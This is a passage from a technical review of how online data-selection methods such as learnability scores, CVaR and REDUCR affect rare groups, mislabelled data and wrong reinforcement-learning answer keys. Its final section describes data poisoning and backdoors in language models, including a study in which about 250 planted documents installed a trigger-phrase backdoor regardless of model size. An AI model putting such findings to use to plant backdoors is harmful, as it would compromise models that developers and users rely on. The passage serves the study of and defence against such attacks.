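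On CelebA, too, the best α was much larger than the smallest group's share of the data. Worst-group accuracy with trimming was highest when α was 25%, about 30 times that share. The mathematical bound on the group's loss is very loose at that setting, so the gain must come mainly from how training works in practice.

Zhai and colleagues prove a limit on the worst group's loss with trimming as well. It is either three times the trimmed CVaR or

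3 × σ × √(ε / (1 − ε)) / α,

whichever is larger, where α is the smallest group's share and σ limits the root mean square of the loss. Even without any special training, a group with share α can't have an average loss above σ/√α. Comparing the two expressions shows that the proof adds information only if ε is less than roughly α/9. For a 10% group, that means about 1% bad data, far below the 8% in the example above.

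More recent theory gives a stronger guarantee for simpler models. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, point out that CVaR and similar objectives can amplify the effect of outliers. They measure shifts in the data by how far examples move, not by how much their weights change. Even if an adversary has corrupted a fraction ε of the training data, their algorithm estimates the worst-case loss to within an error proportional to √ε. The proof covers generalized linear models, such as logistic regression, but not deep networks.

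#### Removing outliers before adding weight

Just Train Twice has the same weakness as CVaR, because its error set can contain mislabelled examples. Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, removed outliers from the error set before repeating the remaining examples. They identified outliers by each example's distance from the average of its labelled class in the last hidden layer's features, scaled by how much the class varies in each direction.

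On MultiNLI, the filter raised worst-group accuracy from 75.5% to 77.3% without changing average accuracy. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against evidence, average accuracy rose from 86.8% to 87.4%, but worst-group accuracy stayed at about 50%.

Of 100 sampled FEVER examples that the filter marked as outliers, 24 had wrong labels and the other 76 had no annotation error. Of 100 sampled examples that it kept, 1 had a wrong label. Most of the removed FEVER examples belonged to the class of supported claims, which includes the worst group (supported claims with a negation word). The filter may therefore have removed some valid members of that group along with the errors, which could explain why the group's accuracy didn't improve.

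### The long-tail argument

Trimming and filtering remove the most unusual training examples. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that doing without such examples can greatly reduce accuracy when the data have a long tail. In his model of the data, each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird seen from different angles. Some are common, but many are so rare that the training data contain only one example of each, which he calls a singleton.

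Suppose the model can't work out the label of a singleton from the other data. It can then predict the label only by memorizing it. Feldman defines memorization as a difference between two probabilities:

memorization = P(model predicts the label if the example is in the training data) − P(model predicts the label if it is not).

Whether it is useful to memorize a subpopulation's only training example depends on how common the subpopulation is. If its frequency is about 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, new members will appear in use about as often as they did in training. If it is much rarer, the model will almost never encounter another member. A learner can't distinguish these cases from a single example, so it must memorize some useless outliers to avoid missing the useful rare cases.

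Feldman puts a number on the cost of not fitting singletons:

extra error ≥ τ × (expected number of singletons the model does not fit),

where τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once. He works out an example with 50,000 examples and 50,000 possible subpopulations, in which the second most common is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on (a Zipf distribution). Here τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are singletons. With ten equally common classes, a guess is right a tenth of the time, so ignoring all the singletons adds about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points, to an error rate that is 15% at best.

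The argument also applies to some wrong labels. The model should memorize a mislabelled singleton because its label is still the best available evidence about its subpopulation. In a common subpopulation, the other examples reveal the right label, and memorizing a wrong one can do harm.

#### Evidence from image classifiers

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by training thousands of networks on random subsets, each containing 70% of the data, and comparing the networks that had seen a given image with those that hadn't. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing a random subset of the same size lowered it by 2.6 points.

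They also found 1,641 pairs of images in which one memorized training image clearly improved accuracy on one test image. These pairs involved 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set. For 1,298 of these test images, only one training image had this effect, as the theory predicts for singletons. The highly memorized images were a mixture of unusual and mislabelled ones, so an image with a high score isn't necessarily useful.

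*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that memorization may lower accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical data sets.

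#### What this implies for selection

High-loss selection should favour singletons at first, because their loss stays high until the model fits them. Preferring low-loss examples or trimming the highest-loss ones would tend to exclude them. If selection skips a singleton throughout training, the model can't memorize its label, which in Feldman's theory raises error on the singleton's subpopulation. In single-pass training, skipping the singleton once has the same effect.

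In Feldman's theory, a model benefits from a singleton by fitting its label, so repeating the example adds nothing once the model predicts that label reliably. By then the example's loss is low, and a rule that prefers high-loss examples selects others instead. The same rule also repeatedly selects mislabelled examples from common subpopulations, where memorization can do harm. The long-tail argument therefore supports giving every rare example a chance of selection, but it does not support favouring high-loss examples without limit.

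### More exposure and better accuracy

Selecting a group more often doesn't add new examples to it. If a group of 20 images has an enrichment factor of 6, the model trains on each image six times as often, but the group still has only 20 images. The benefit depends on how well the model's predictions for these images carry over to new members of the group, which Feldman calls coupling. If coupling is weak, a model can fit a rare image perfectly but gain little accuracy on the rest of its subpopulation.

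Experiments with Just Train Twice show that more exposure to a group in training does not always improve accuracy on it. Liu and colleagues updated the error set during the second stage, which makes the method more like online selection. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.6% when they updated the set every 50 epochs, 86.8% every 30 epochs, 72.1% every 20 and 77.1% every 10. Online selection recomputes its choice at every step, so it may have the same problem, but the experiment covered only one data set.

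This may be because the high-loss examples change during training. When Liu and colleagues trained with CVaR on Waterbirds, the worst group's share of the high-loss slice varied between 1% and 10%, and at times the slice contained only 20% of the group's images. As the model improves on a group, that group's losses fall and other examples replace it in the slice, which can let the model return to the shortcut.

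A selected set can also be enriched in a group but miss most of its examples. On CelebA, the worst group made up a slightly larger share of the high-loss slice in CVaR training than of the error set in Just Train Twice. However, the slice was so small that it contained only 13% of the group's images, while the error set contained nearly 95%. Worst-group accuracy was 64.4% with CVaR and 81.1% with Just Train Twice, the opposite of the order that enrichment alone would have suggested.

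Random examples from a group can be almost as useful for training as its hardest ones. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the error set, which contains the images the first model got wrong, with a random image from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86%. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on the right groups more often, and very little came from the particular images in the error set.

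Label errors can also make a group look better represented than it is. Blond men in CelebA are a group defined partly by the label, so a dark-haired man wrongly labelled "blond" counts as a member. Suppose 40% of the images show men who aren't blond, and 0.5% of those images are wrongly labelled "blond". These errors would make up 0.2% of the data, or a quarter of a group whose recorded share is 0.8%. They would probably have some of the highest losses in the group, so selecting high-loss examples would raise the group's recorded share partly by adding errors.

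Extra weight on a group works only if the model can't memorize the group's images. Liu and colleagues found that CVaR and Just Train Twice needed early stopping or strong L2 regularization, which fits Byrd and Lipton's finding that the effect of weights fades in large networks. This seems to conflict with the long-tail argument that limits on memorization hurt rare groups most, probably because the groups are rare in different ways. A waterbird on land looks like the many waterbirds on water, so the model can recognize it from shared features, but a species that appears once may resemble nothing else in the data, in which case the model has to memorize it.

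### Class bias from data pruning

Studies of one-off pruning, though only indirect evidence about online selection, have measured the effect on individual classes in more detail.

Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, compared several pruning methods on image classifiers and found that good average accuracy often came with very poor accuracy on some classes. The worst method in this respect was Dynamic Uncertainty, which keeps images whose predicted probability for the recorded label varies most during training. It had some of the best average results on CIFAR-100 with one type of network. But when it kept a tenth of the images, it removed some classes entirely, and it pruned most heavily from classes that the model already classified poorly.

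The methods closest to high-loss selection did less damage. EL2N keeps images whose predicted probabilities, early in training, are far from the recorded label. Katharopoulos and Fleuret's score uses the same quantity. GraNd uses the gradient norm. Both EL2N and GraNd had a relatively low class bias, and some of the methods did slightly better than training on the full data set when they removed only a little data. These results show that average accuracy can't rule out harm to the worst class, but not that preferring high-loss examples generally causes it.

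Vysogorets and colleagues then tried a simpler approach. Their method sets the share of each class to keep in proportion to the model's error rate on it, and chooses images at random within the class:

share of class k to keep ∝ 1 − accuracy on class k.

If this would require more images than a class has, the method keeps the whole class and gives the remaining places to other classes. On CIFAR-100, removing half of the images this way raised worst-class accuracy from 35.8% with the full data to 45.4% and lowered average accuracy by less than 6 points. Choosing images at random within each class also worked well when the class shares came from the other pruning methods, often better than using the images those methods chose.

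A simple case with two equally common classes helps explain why. Each example has one measurement, which averages −1 in one class and 1 in the other, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. The threshold with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide one. Keeping twice as many examples of the wide class as of the narrow one, chosen at random within each class, moves the threshold so that both error rates are 9.1%.

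Pruning the most typical examples of both classes also increases the wide class's share of the training data, but it hardly moves the threshold because it keeps the nearby examples that determine the threshold's position. A class's share can therefore grow without the class becoming easier for the model to recognize.

In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) found a smaller effect on ImageNet. Every pruning score they tested, except random selection, made class sizes more unequal, whether they kept the hard images or the easy ones. In many classes, nearly all the images had low scores or nearly all had high scores, so a single cutoff removed far more of some classes than of others. To limit this, they kept at least half as many images from each class as they would have kept by removing the same share of every class.

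After pruning to 80% of the images, per-class accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained on the full data, though the hardest classes lost slightly more than the others. This is reassuring about light pruning, but online selection often discards 50% to 90% of each candidate batch, usually without keeping a minimum from each class.

Sorscher and colleagues also found, in theory and in experiments on CIFAR-10, that keeping the hardest examples worked best with a large data set, while keeping the easiest worked best with a small one, because the model first needs to learn the basic pattern. They varied the size of the whole data set, not of single groups. If the same holds within a group, a model that has seen only a few dozen of its members may learn more from typical ones than from those with the highest losses.

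## Learnability scores and what they do to rare groups

Selecting high-loss examples trains the model more on rare groups, but also on label errors, because both have high losses under the current model. The learnability score avoids most label errors by subtracting a reference model's loss. But it can also give low scores to valid rare examples, because a reference model that has seen few similar examples also predicts their labels poorly.

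### Deriving the score from held-out loss

Mindermann and colleagues aim to train next on the candidate that would most reduce the loss on a held-out set. Finding it directly would mean training on each candidate in turn and measuring the held-out loss each time. That would take far too much computation, so they use Bayes' rule to avoid it.

Let D be the data the model has trained on so far, H the held-out set and (x, y) a candidate. Let p(H | D) be the probability that a model trained on D gives to all the labels in H together, so that −log p(H | D) is the total held-out loss. If inputs without labels carry no information about the labels of other examples, Bayes' rule gives

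p(H | D, (x, y)) = p(H | D) × p(y | x, D, H) / p(y | x, D).

Taking logarithms turns this into a difference between two losses on the candidate:

reduction in total held-out loss = L(y | x; D) − L(y | x; D, H).

The first term is the loss of the current model, and the second is the loss of a model that has also learned the held-out set. The equation holds because if the held-out labels make the candidate's label easier to predict, the candidate's label makes the held-out labels easier to predict by the same amount. Suppose the current model gives the photograph's label, "frog", a probability of 0.05, and a model that has also learned the held-out set gives it 0.8. The score is log(0.8 / 0.05), or about 2.8, so training on the photograph would lower the total held-out loss by about that much.

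This is exact only for ideal Bayesian models, which average over all possible parameter settings in proportion to how well each explains the data. Mindermann and colleagues make three approximations to get a usable rule:

- One network replaces Bayesian inference, and it takes a single gradient step on each batch.
- A frozen reference model, trained only on H, replaces the model trained on both D and H, which would need retraining after every step.
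- The reference model can be much smaller and less accurate than the model in training.

To measure the effect, they compared the resulting rankings with those from five networks retrained to convergence after every step, using handwritten digits with 10% random label noise and some duplicated images. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.76 with one network, 0.63 when the reference model was also frozen, and 0.51 when that frozen model had a quarter of the parameters. Some of the disagreement arises because models that select different data become less alike as they train. Even so, the practical score follows the ideal ranking only loosely, so the case for using it rests more on its results than on its derivation.

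#### Freezing the reference model

Freezing the reference model helps when some labels are wrong. If the reference model also trains on the selected data, it gradually learns the same wrong labels as the current model, so both losses fall together and the difference between them can stay large. With a frozen reference model, the score of a mislabelled example falls as the current model memorizes it. On CIFAR-10 with 20% random label noise, accuracy reached 88.6% with the frozen reference model and 86.1% with the updated one. The updated reference model also became less accurate over time.

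The disadvantage is that a frozen model's loss stays high for the whole run on rare examples missing from the held-out set, such as photographs of an uncommon frog species. In the exact formula, the second model also learns from the training data, so its loss on these frogs would fall after it had trained on a few photographs of them.

In their 2021 workshop paper, Mindermann and colleagues call the approximation reasonable when the model has trained on much less data than the held-out set contains, or when the reference model has little capacity to fit more. The first condition can fail early in training. On Clothing-1M, the held-out set was a tenth the size of the training set, and each pass selected a tenth of the training images, so after one pass the model had trained on about as many images as the held-out set contained.

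### Four examples

Suppose a model is partway through learning to recognize frogs and must choose among four photographs, all labelled "frog". The losses are invented.

| Photograph | Current model's loss | Reference model's loss | Learnability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned: an ordinary frog the model already recognizes | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Mislabelled: a dog | 4.0 | 4.2 | −0.2 |
| Common but unlearned: a tree frog, of which there are many | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
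| Rare but valid: a species with almost no other photographs | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

High-loss selection would choose the dog mislabeled "frog" first and the rare tree frog second. The learnability score puts the tree frog far ahead because the reference model learned to recognize tree frogs from other photographs. Neither model can predict the dog's wrong label, so its loss is high under both and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

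Subtracting the reference model's loss also cancels most of the rare frog's loss. If the held-out set had contained dozens of photographs of this species, the reference model's loss might have been 0.5 and the score 2.5, the highest of the four. The rare frog scores higher than the tree frog once the reference model's loss on it drops below 0.8. The same photograph can rank first or score very low, depending on what else is in the held-out set.

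A high reference loss, like a high current loss, may mean that the label is wrong or that the model has seen too few similar examples. Feldman's singletons, the kinds of example that appear only once in the training data, are the extreme case. Many have no counterpart in the held-out set, so their scores stay near zero and the current model may never train on them.

The low score fits the method's aim, because learning a species that rarely appears in the held-out set barely lowers the average held-out loss. This is a problem when people care more about accuracy on that species than its share of the held-out set implies.

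### What the score fixes

The clearest benefit is resistance to random label errors. The table shows the final percent accuracy that Mindermann and colleagues report. The noisy versions have 10% random label noise, and Clothing-1M has naturally occurring label errors.

| Data set | Uniform selection | Learnability score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 87 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10, noisy | 85 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 54 | 61 |
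| CIFAR-100, noisy | 50 | 60 |
| CINIC-10, clean | 80 | 83 |
| CINIC-10, noisy | 78 | 82 |
| Clothing-1M | 70 | 72 |

Label noise reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point when the learnability score was used to select data, while strict high-loss selection collapsed on the same data. Training was also faster with the learnability score. On noisy CIFAR-10, the model reached 75% accuracy in 27 epochs, compared with 62 epochs for uniform selection.

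Both terms of the score matter. Selecting the images with the lowest reference loss also avoids wrong labels, but it reached only 62% accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 because it keeps choosing easy images that the model has already learned.

The score also works when label errors follow a pattern. If half of the handwritten 2s are labeled "5", a good reference model has a loss of about 0.7 on them whichever label they have. Once the current model reaches the same loss, their score is zero and the method favors other examples. The learnability score remained effective in experiments with such errors and with ambiguous digits. In the 2021 workshop paper, Mindermann and colleagues added images of random pixels to the digit data, and the score selected fewer of these images than a method that selects examples on which models disagree.

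Part of the gain in final accuracy probably comes from extra data. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the reference model learned from the half of the training images that the main model never used, and uniform selection got no benefit from that half. Mindermann and colleagues also ran a version without held-out data, in which two small reference models each trained on one half of the training set and scored the other. On clean CIFAR-100, selecting by learnability then gave 68.1% accuracy and uniform selection 67.8%, which cut the lead from 7 points to 0.3. The lead was 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on CINIC-10. Training was still faster, reaching 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 47 epochs instead of 177.

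### Fewer examples from rare classes

Mindermann and colleagues tested the effect on rare classes with an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100. They kept every image from 20 randomly chosen classes and only 6% of the images from the other 80, so about 80% of the data came from 20% of the classes.

Unlike selection by loss or gradient norm, selection by learnability score picked slightly fewer images from the rare classes than uniform selection did, giving them an enrichment factor a little below 1. This happened with both a full-sized and a small reference model. The held-out set also contained few images from the rare classes, and both reference models had higher losses on those classes.

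Mindermann and colleagues count this as a success, because an image from a common class is 17 times as likely to appear in use as one from a rare class. The test counted selections and didn't measure accuracy on the rare classes. A slightly lower share may not hurt a class if the method picks its most useful images.

### Worst-class accuracy

Bankes and colleagues directly measured each model's accuracy on the class where it did worst. The table shows test accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs for CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 and five for the other datasets. MNLI (MultiNLI) contains pairs of sentences, and QQP contains pairs of questions that may or may not have the same meaning.

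| Data set | Average, uniform | Average, learnability | Worst class, uniform | Worst class, learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing-1M | 69.60 | 71.07 | 39.23 | 27.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.09 | 90.00 | 75.01 | 78.80 |
| CINIC-10 | 79.51 | 82.09 | 64.70 | 69.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.94 | 60.95 | 10.59 | 16.0 |
| MNLI | 79.19 | 80.89 | 74.70 | 76.74 |
| QQP | 85.05 | 86.88 | 73.21 | 78.21 |

On Clothing-1M, the learnability score raised average accuracy by 1.5 points but lowered worst-class accuracy by 11.5 points. The worst-class result had a standard deviation of about 10 points across runs. The drop is about 2.2 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

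On the other five data sets, worst-class accuracy rose by 2 to 5.4 points, so the learnability score doesn't generally harm the worst class. A class can be the worst because it is hard to learn rather than rare, in which case the reference model may have been trained on many examples of it.

The results also depend on which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, researchers evaluate. Bankes and colleagues repeated the comparison with checkpoints chosen by worst-class accuracy on validation data. The next table shows worst-class accuracy in percent. It includes their own method, REDUCR, and selection by loss, which draws examples at random with probabilities based on their loss rank.

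| Data set | Uniform | Selection by loss | Learnability | REDUCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing-1M | 39.23 | 49.02 | 32.19 | 53.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.01 | 79.32 | 81.23 | 83.29 |
| CINIC-10 | 70.86 | 68.89 | 73.44 | 75.30 |
| MNLI | 76.88 | 75.75 | 78.04 | 79.45 |
| QQP | 84.50 | 85.49 | 82.60 | 86.61 |

In this comparison, the learnability score did worse than uniform selection on QQP and Clothing-1M, the two data sets with clearly unequal classes. Bankes and colleagues had removed examples from one QQP class until it made up 22% of the data, and one Clothing-1M class is especially rare in training. On both data sets, selection by loss did better than uniform selection for the worst class. One would expect this pattern if the reference model had seen too little of the small class, but five data sets aren't enough to confirm that explanation, and Clothing-1M also has many wrong labels.

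The figures for uniform selection on Clothing-1M and CIFAR-10 are the same as in the ordinary comparison, so those checkpoints may not have been chosen for their performance on the worst class. Choosing them that way would probably raise both figures, which would widen the gap on Clothing-1M and reduce the learnability score's lead on CIFAR-10.

### Class weights and class-specific reference models

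REDUCR changes the aim from low average held-out loss to low held-out loss on the worst class. It makes two changes to the learnability score: it trains a separate reference model for each class, and it gives more weight to classes on which the current model does badly. It works as follows:

1. Before the main training, train one reference model per class on the held-out set. In the model for class c, examples of class c count ten times as much as the others for images, or five times as much for text.
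2. Give every class the same weight, 1/C for C classes.
3. Score each candidate by comparing the current model with every reference model:

 score = Σ w_c × max(0, current loss − loss of the reference model for class c).

4. Train on the candidates with the highest scores.
5. Raise the weights of classes with a high held-out loss, lower the others so that they still add up to 1, and repeat from step 3.

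In an example with only two classes, "frog" and "bird", the rare frog from before has a current loss of 3.0. The frog specialist has a loss of 1.0 on it and the bird specialist 2.9. With equal weights, the score is 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05. If the model does badly on frogs and the frog weight rises to 0.8, the score becomes 1.62. The higher weight adds little to the score of a dog labelled "frog" if the frog specialist can't predict that label either. A class can therefore get priority without its label errors getting as much.

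The formula sets negative differences to zero so that specialists unsuited to a candidate don't count against it. Without this limit, a bird specialist's enormous loss on an unusual frog could cancel the frog specialist's contribution to the score.

The weights change slowly. For each class, step 5 computes

a_c = (sum of the differences in step 3 over the selected batch) − (average held-out loss on class c),

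multiplies w_c by exp(−η × a_c), and rescales the weights. Bankes and colleagues set η to 0.0001. If the held-out losses of two classes differ by 1 and the other term is equal, the ratio of their weights grows by a factor of about 2.7 over 10,000 steps. When they removed the held-out loss from the update, repeated runs no longer agreed on which classes to favour, and worst-class accuracy fell.

On Clothing-1M, REDUCR reached a worst-class accuracy of 53.91% and the highest average accuracy, 72.69%. The average rose partly because the worst class is much more common in the test data than in the training data. REDUCR's lead over the next best method in worst-class accuracy was originally about 14 points, but it fell to 5 when the competing models' checkpoints were chosen by worst-class accuracy, so some of the lead came from how those checkpoints were chosen. With a newer network, ConvNeXt,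 REDUCR again had the highest mean worst-class accuracy, but the difference over three runs wasn't statistically significant.

In a separate experiment, Bankes and colleagues cut the cat class in CIFAR-10 from 10% to 1% of both the training and validation data. Accuracy fell less with REDUCR than with uniform selection or the learnability score, and REDUCR's median result was 14% better than the learnability score's. This is more direct evidence that having too few examples in both data sets causes the problem, because the images themselves were unchanged.

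The resources REDUCR needs grow in proportion to the number of classes. For CIFAR-100, Bankes and colleagues divided the 100 classes into 20 groups and trained a specialist for each group. After 10,000 steps, REDUCR's worst-class accuracy was 26%, compared with 16% for the learnability score and 17.6% for selection by loss. Selection by loss caught up after another 10,000 steps.

The larger restriction is that REDUCR needs class labels. Like separate selection thresholds for each class, it can't protect a rare species within the class "frog", or speakers of a dialect in a text data set that doesn't record dialect. Someone could in principle add these groups as classes, but they would need labels for the groups and enough held-out examples to train a specialist for each.

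### Who chooses the held-out set

Mindermann and colleagues note that selection could favour rare groups, because models learn the majority faster, or neglect them, because those groups contribute less to the held-out loss. For future study, they propose training the reference model on an unbiased held-out set, even when the training data are biased. They report no experiment on this proposal.

The derivation shows why increasing a rare group's share of the held-out set might work. The score estimates the reduction in total held-out loss, so each group counts in proportion to its held-out share. If a group makes up 1% of both the training data and the held-out set, an improvement on its members counts 1% as much as the same improvement on everyone. Raising its held-out share to 20% makes that improvement count 20 times as much and gives the reference model more examples of the group to learn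 from.

There is no neutral way to fill the held-out set. It could include equal numbers from each group, or match the proportions in the population or among expected users. Each option would be defensible, and each would lead to different training examples. Whoever chooses the set therefore decides how much each group counts, and any group that nobody thought to list has its share set by chance. This choice is easy to overlook because the held-out set may be a small file that never appears in the training data. An attacker who could alter that file could also influence selection.

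Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, show that the held-out set strongly affects the score. They fine-tuned language models on questions and answers about many topics but drew the held-out set only from sports. Sports examples then received higher average scores than examples on other topics, both with a reference model and with their own variant. They intended this, because they wanted a model that was good at sports questions. A held-out set that accidentally contained little on some topic would presumably lower that topic's scores too.

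Their variant doesn't need a reference model. It puts the three held-out examples most similar to the candidate into the model's prompt and measures how much they reduce the loss:

score = loss without the held-out examples − loss with them in the prompt.

It then uses the scores to weight examples instead of discarding any. When a language model compared the resulting models' answers, the variant won 45.5% to 56.7% of comparisons with the reference-model version, so the two performed about equally. The variant added about 1.5% to training time, compared with 10% for the reference model. On school mathematics problems with deliberately corrupted solutions, its accuracy came close to that of training on the original solutions.

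The variant could still miss rare examples. If the held-out set contains nothing like the candidate, even the three most similar examples may not help, and the score stays low. Zhang and colleagues warn that a noisy or unrepresentative held-out set can hurt performance on new data even when alignment with that set looks strong.

### Tokens, languages and image-text pairs

In language models, selection can act on single tokens, as in Rho-1, a 2024 method described in *ssToken* (2025). Rho-1 first produces a reference model by training the base model further on a high-quality data set related to the task. It then gives each token a learnability score, called the excess loss, and trains on a fixed share of the tokens, those with the highest scores. The method is based on the observation that, during further training, the loss falls on some tokens but stays high, stays low or rises on others.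 According to *ssToken*, methods of this kind have substantially outperformed training on every token. *No Train No Gain* found weaker results for methods that select whole texts.

Tokens whose loss stays high include typing errors, but they can also include rare names and words from languages the model knows poorly. In an invented example, the reference model has trained on English mathematics. A Bengali word has a loss of 6.0 under the current model and 6.1 under the reference model, so its score is −0.1, about the same as that of a random string of characters. The English term "eigenvalue" has losses of 3.0 and 0.5, so it scores 2.5. Selection by this score can therefore exclude valid text simply because a high-quality reference set doesn't cover it.

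*Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes steps to prevent this while training a family of language models that grew in stages to 120 billion parameters. One stage used the OPUS selector, which favours text whose gradient update points in the same direction as the update for a small reference set. OPUS differs from the learnability score but depends on reference data in a similar way. The reference set was mostly English, and text in nine Indian scripts made up less than 4% of the training corpus.

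Shravan expected the selector to give low scores to Indian-language text and some kinds of code and reasoning data. The training recipe therefore reserved 8% of every batch for data that bypassed the selector: 6% for Indian-language text and 2% for reasoning, code and instruction data. Shravan turned the selector off in a later stage because most of the remaining text was difficult material, including LaTeX and assembly code, which the selector would have scored low.

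This is evidence of a practical concern but not of measured harm, because Shravan didn't compare the model with one trained without the reserved share. A configuration error also made the reserved data about 57% of each batch instead of 8% for roughly 23,000 steps, so a fixed share protects a group only if someone checks the batches used in training.

For image-text models such as SigLIP 2, a pair's learnability score also depends on the other pairs in the batch, because these models learn to match each image with its own text and not with the other texts. A photograph of a rare frog is easy to match if no other text in the batch mentions a frog. The current model and the reference model may then both have a low loss, so the score is close to zero even if the current model can't distinguish the species from any other. The same pair could score much higher in a batch with several species of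 frog.

### Reinforcement-learning prompts and wrong answer keys

Reinforcement learning is now a common way to train language models to reason. The model makes several attempts at a question, and a program rewards those whose final answer matches an answer key. "Learnability" has a different meaning here. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability*, define it as the variance of success,

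p × (1 − p),

where p is the share of attempts that earn the reward. The variance is highest, 0.25, when half of the attempts succeed, and zero when all succeed or all fail. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relates the same quantity to how far training can move the model, and keeps only questions with intermediate success rates. Foster and colleagues found that preferring questions with a high variance raised final accuracy and could cut the number of training steps to a third.

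This score has no reference model, so nothing in it tests whether the key is right. With eight attempts per question, five typical cases look like this:

| Question | Rewarded attempts | p × (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Right key, already learned | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Right key, partly learned | 4 of 8 | 0.25 |
| Right key, still too hard | 0 of 8 | 0 |
| Wrong key that the model never produces | 0 of 8 | 0 |
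| Wrong key that matches a common mistake | 4 of 8 | 0.25 |

The score skips a question with a wrong answer key if the model never produces the keyed answer, but it also skips valid questions that are too hard for the model to ever answer correctly. If the wrong key matches a common mistake, the question gets top priority, and training then rewards the mistake.

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong answer key "active" if the model can produce that answer and "inactive" if it can't. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 mathematics questions, some with wrong keys, and measured its average accuracy on six mathematics tests, which was 24.8% before training.

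| Share of wrong keys | Inactive keys | Active keys |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

The model wastes attempts on questions with inactive keys, and it can learn errors from active ones. With 90% active keys, it ended up less accurate than before training. These runs didn't select questions by variance, but a rule that did could increase this harm by favouring active keys.

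Selecting questions with a low loss doesn't solve the problem. With half of the keys wrong and active, it lowered accuracy from 35.5% to 18.1%, while random selection gave 34.8%. Yang and colleagues explain that a low loss in this setting often means that the attempts were all right or all wrong, so the model had little to learn. They raised accuracy to 41.9% by instead replacing a key when the model's most common answer stayed the same over time and became more frequent.

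Dynamic sampling, which drops questions on which all attempts get the same reward, doesn't correct for wrong keys either. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) tested five improved training algorithms, two of them with dynamic sampling, on mathematics questions of which half had wrong keys. None beat the basic algorithm by more than 2% on every test, and all remained 3.1% to 7.3% below the basic algorithm trained with correct keys. The wrong keys were earlier mistakes by the same model, so many were probably active. When all the keys were wrong, the model earned more than twice as much reward as it did with correct ones.

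Some earlier studies had concluded that this kind of training tolerates wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong keys in one widely discussed data set were right. When they removed those, training only on wrong keys gave 8% to 10% lower accuracy than training on correct ones. Natural errors lowered accuracy by a similar amount. In a sample of 600 database questions, 62% had errors, and models trained on the original sample were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on a corrected version.

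An unreliable checker can have the same effect as a wrong answer key. In experiments on programming tasks, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) found that wrong solutions became rarer during training if the checker was reliable enough. Below that threshold, they became more common until they dominated.

Hard valid questions have a further disadvantage, because a few attempts give a poor estimate of p. If the model solves a question 5% of the time, there is about a 66% chance that eight attempts will all fail (0.95^8), and the filter would then treat the question as impossible. With 64 attempts, the chance that all of them fail drops to about 4%. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) re-examined a set of hard questions that researchers had described as unlearnable. From the same candidates, the published rule for combining five runs identified 74 such questions, and another rule identified 228.

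## Poisoned examples

In data poisoning, someone deliberately plants records in the training data to change how the model behaves, whereas wrong labels and wrong answer keys are usually accidents. The attacker may want to make the model worse in general, teach it false claims or install a backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase or a faint pattern in an image. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor.

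A poisoned record has no effect unless the selection rule picks it. If picked, it may take up a larger share of training than of the pool (an enrichment factor E above 1). Attackers can also tailor their records to the rule, which makes poisoning different from accidental errors. Few poisoning experiments use online selection, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### How many poisoned examples are enough

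For some backdoors, the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The training text contained 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor didn't work with 100 documents, but it worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents were 0.00016% of their training tokens. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference to the number of poisoned examples an attacker needed.

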